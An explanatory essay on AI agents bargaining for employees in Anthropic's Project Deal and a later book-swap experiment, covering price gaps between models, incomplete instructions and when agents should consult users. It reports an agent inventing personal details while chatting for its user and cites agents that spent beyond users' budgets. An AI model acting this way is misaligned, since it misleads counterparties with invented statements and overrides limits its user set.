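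Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 gap estimated for the same item, so much of it probably arose because the two groups bought different things. Even the estimates for the same item may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

The Haiku and Opus agents worked from the same interviews, so the price gap probably reflects how well they bargained. A low price therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent misunderstood its user. The user would be mistaken, though, to assume that the agent had got about as good a deal as any agent could.

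### Losses that people did not notice

For the survey, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as neutral. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

People may have thought some deals were unfair despite these averages, because the scale had unfairness at both ends and a deal that seemed unfair to the seller could cancel out one that seemed unfair to the buyer. But the answers about satisfaction were similar, with deals by Opus agents rated 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

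Participants also ranked the four sets of results from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would often produce a split this uneven. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for the better model, but people had no overwhelming preference for it, even when they could see both sets of results.

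A price difference of a few dollars on one item is easy to overlook when the sets contain different goods. Some participants also cared about more than money. One told Claude that he was trading with coworkers, so it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". He might not have regarded a slightly lower price as a loss.

In an ordinary market the loss would be harder to notice, because the seller of the bicycle would see only the $38. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they were worse off. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that Vaccaro, who led the tournament study, said AI could give similar expertise to people who cannot pay a professional negotiator. She also said it could widen the gap if the most advanced systems go mainly to the wealthy.

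### Friendly and aggressive users

Some participants asked for friendly agents and others for tough ones. One wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on whether an item sold, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

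The requested manner changed how the agents wrote much more than what they earned. The cowboy's agent, for example, stayed in character throughout its negotiation for the bicycle and advertised a toy dog with a speech about drought and dust storms. In the MIT tournament, by contrast, warmth had helped agents reach more deals.

Differences between users may still affect the results when agents bargain for them. A person who names a high asking price has told the agent how hard to bargain, even without using the word "aggressive". Anthropic accounted for asking prices, which isolated the effect of the requested style but left out one of the main ways a demanding user might get a different result from a modest one.

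Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its findings and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. If so, giving everyone the same model would not make their results equal. People who state their aims clearly or choose a better strategy would keep an advantage in every deal their agents make.

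Project Deal may have reduced this advantage by having Claude interview the participants. Someone who might not think to write down a minimum price can still give one when asked. Anthropic did not compare the interview with prompts that people wrote themselves, so this is a guess, but interviews would be a simple remedy to test.

### What nobody thought to say

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste with surprising accuracy from a ten-minute interview, but it had not inferred that he didn't need a second snowboard.

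Economists would call his instructions an incomplete contract, meaning an agreement that does not cover every situation that may arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything and would not have time to write it all down. A human agent usually fills gaps in instructions using custom, common sense or knowledge of the person who gave them. For example, a friend sent to buy a snowboard would probably have asked whether he already had that one.

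Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They argue that contracts between people work because culture and law supply the terms the parties left out, and that AI systems need some way to draw on the same terms. An agent that followed only the written instructions would miss most of the agreement as its user understood it.

Instructions about price can be similarly ambiguous. Suppose a woman tells her agent she would take $30 for a lamp. She may mean that $30 is her reservation price and expect the agent to ask for more. Or she may mean that $30 is a fair price and that she would be embarrassed to charge a colleague $50. An agent that misreads her will either sell the lamp for too little or embarrass her. The buyers that Eom and Khandwekar studied made a related mistake when they treated a target price as a hard limit and therefore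 left.

The interview probably didn't resolve the gap in understanding about the second snowboard because the buyer saw no need to check something so obvious, as Clark and Brennan's account would suggest. Once trading began, the agent had nobody to ask.

Agents can also make up information they lack. In Project Deal, one employee offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent took up the offer. During a long exchange, this agent apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home and now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic says such details were invented and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

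These inventions did no harm, and the two employees and the dog later met. But if the agent had invented a free Saturday or a large garden, the dog's owner could have relied on it, and the other employee would have had to honour or withdraw a statement they had never made. The misunderstanding between a person and an agent would then have become one between the two employees.

### Choosing a book for somebody else

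Anthropic published the second experiment in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and haggled over them on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports 201 participants.

The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the ones the participants' agents had inferred from the chat. The agents put the same book first as their users in 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27. Guessing would have matched half of them, 22 or 23.

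Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, and a short conversation about reading may not reveal much more. It is still a weak basis for trading. Suppose two agents each predict that their user would prefer the other user's book, and each prediction independently has a 61 per cent chance of being right. Both agents would agree to swap. The swap would please both users 37 per cent of the time and only one of them 48 per cent of the time. In the remaining 15 per cent of cases, both users would have preferred to keep their own books.

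Better bargaining could not correct this, because the agents would believe the deal benefited both sides. Real agents should do somewhat better than this example suggests, since they are more likely to order two books correctly when they rank them far apart. But the example shows why good trading was not enough. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

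According to Realtid, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much. In Project Deal, users chose the style themselves, so other differences between them could have affected the comparison. In this experiment, Anthropic set the instructions and reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so it provides better evidence that style mattered less than the model.

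NDTV Profit reports that the cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book lower in the ranking so that everybody would get one. Many employees would probably approve of this among colleagues. But people often don't say whether an agent should give up something they want for the benefit of others. If the agent's developer or employer decides this without telling the user, the user may take home a less suitable book and never learn that a better one was available.

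The researchers compare such agents with human professionals. In the United States, a stockbroker must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. According to Realtid, the researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

The ranking of ten books already works as a test of this kind. Before trading, an agent could show its user a few pairs of books, ask which one the user would rather read, and correct its ranking. This would take a minute or two and address what Anthropic identified as the main cause of the shortfall. The agent could also choose the pairs it was least sure about, to learn as much as possible from each answer.

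### When an agent should return to its user

An interview cannot cover every possible offer, so an agent may need to ask its user more questions during the negotiation. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. The report, as relayed by NDTV Profit, relied on two people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes, and was considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance. The company declined to comment.

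In the United States, a lawyer may recommend a settlement, but the client decides whether to accept it. A similar rule in Project Deal would have required employees to approve all 186 deals. It would probably have stopped the agent from buying the second snowboard, because the employee would have recognised it at once. It would also have removed much of the convenience of having an agent.

An agent might interrupt its user only when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, is greater than the cost of the interruption. Suppose one purchase in ten is a mistake that wastes the whole price, and an interruption takes $2 worth of the user's time. The agent should then ask before spending more than $20. It would ask about the bicycle at $65, but not about the 19 ping-pong balls that another agent in Project Deal offered to buy for $3 after its user had told it to choose itself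 a gift for under $5. The median price in Project Deal was $12, so most purchases would have gone ahead without a question.

A price threshold does not depend on the agent recognising its own mistake. The agent that bought the snowboard presumably saw nothing wrong, so a rule to ask only when in doubt might not have helped. But a price threshold can miss mistakes that involve no money, such as committing somebody's weekend to a day with a dog.

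Stopping to consult the employee can also affect the bargaining. Several agents bid for a lab-grown ruby in Project Deal, and one that paused for an hour might have lost it. But an agent that says it needs approval above a certain price may persuade the other side to stay below that price, as Schelling's purchasing agent with a fixed limit might.

Realtid reports that Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. An agent on the other side could check the document to confirm that its counterpart really represents somebody. The document would have to leave out the user's reservation price, or the other side could demand that price. Anthropic is also weighing how suspicious agents should be of each other without becoming "paranoid". An agent must believe some of what its counterpart says to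 learn what the counterpart wants, but it is easy to manipulate if it believes everything.

A signed limit is useful only if the agent keeps to it. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models negotiate purchases for consumers and found that some agents spent more than their users' budgets. Unlike in the case of the second snowboard, the users had stated the relevant term, so asking more questions in the interview would not prevent this failure. Payment software that refuses any purchase over the limit would prevent it, just as an automatic profit check could stop the loss-making contracts Liang and Xu observed.

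None of these safeguards would have helped the person whose bicycle sold for $38. If asked, the seller might well have approved that price for an old bicycle in need of repair. Anthropic only knew the bicycle could sell for $65 because it had run the same market more than once. An ordinary seller would need something else to compare an offer with, such as recent prices for similar bicycles or a second agent's estimate of what the buyer would pay.
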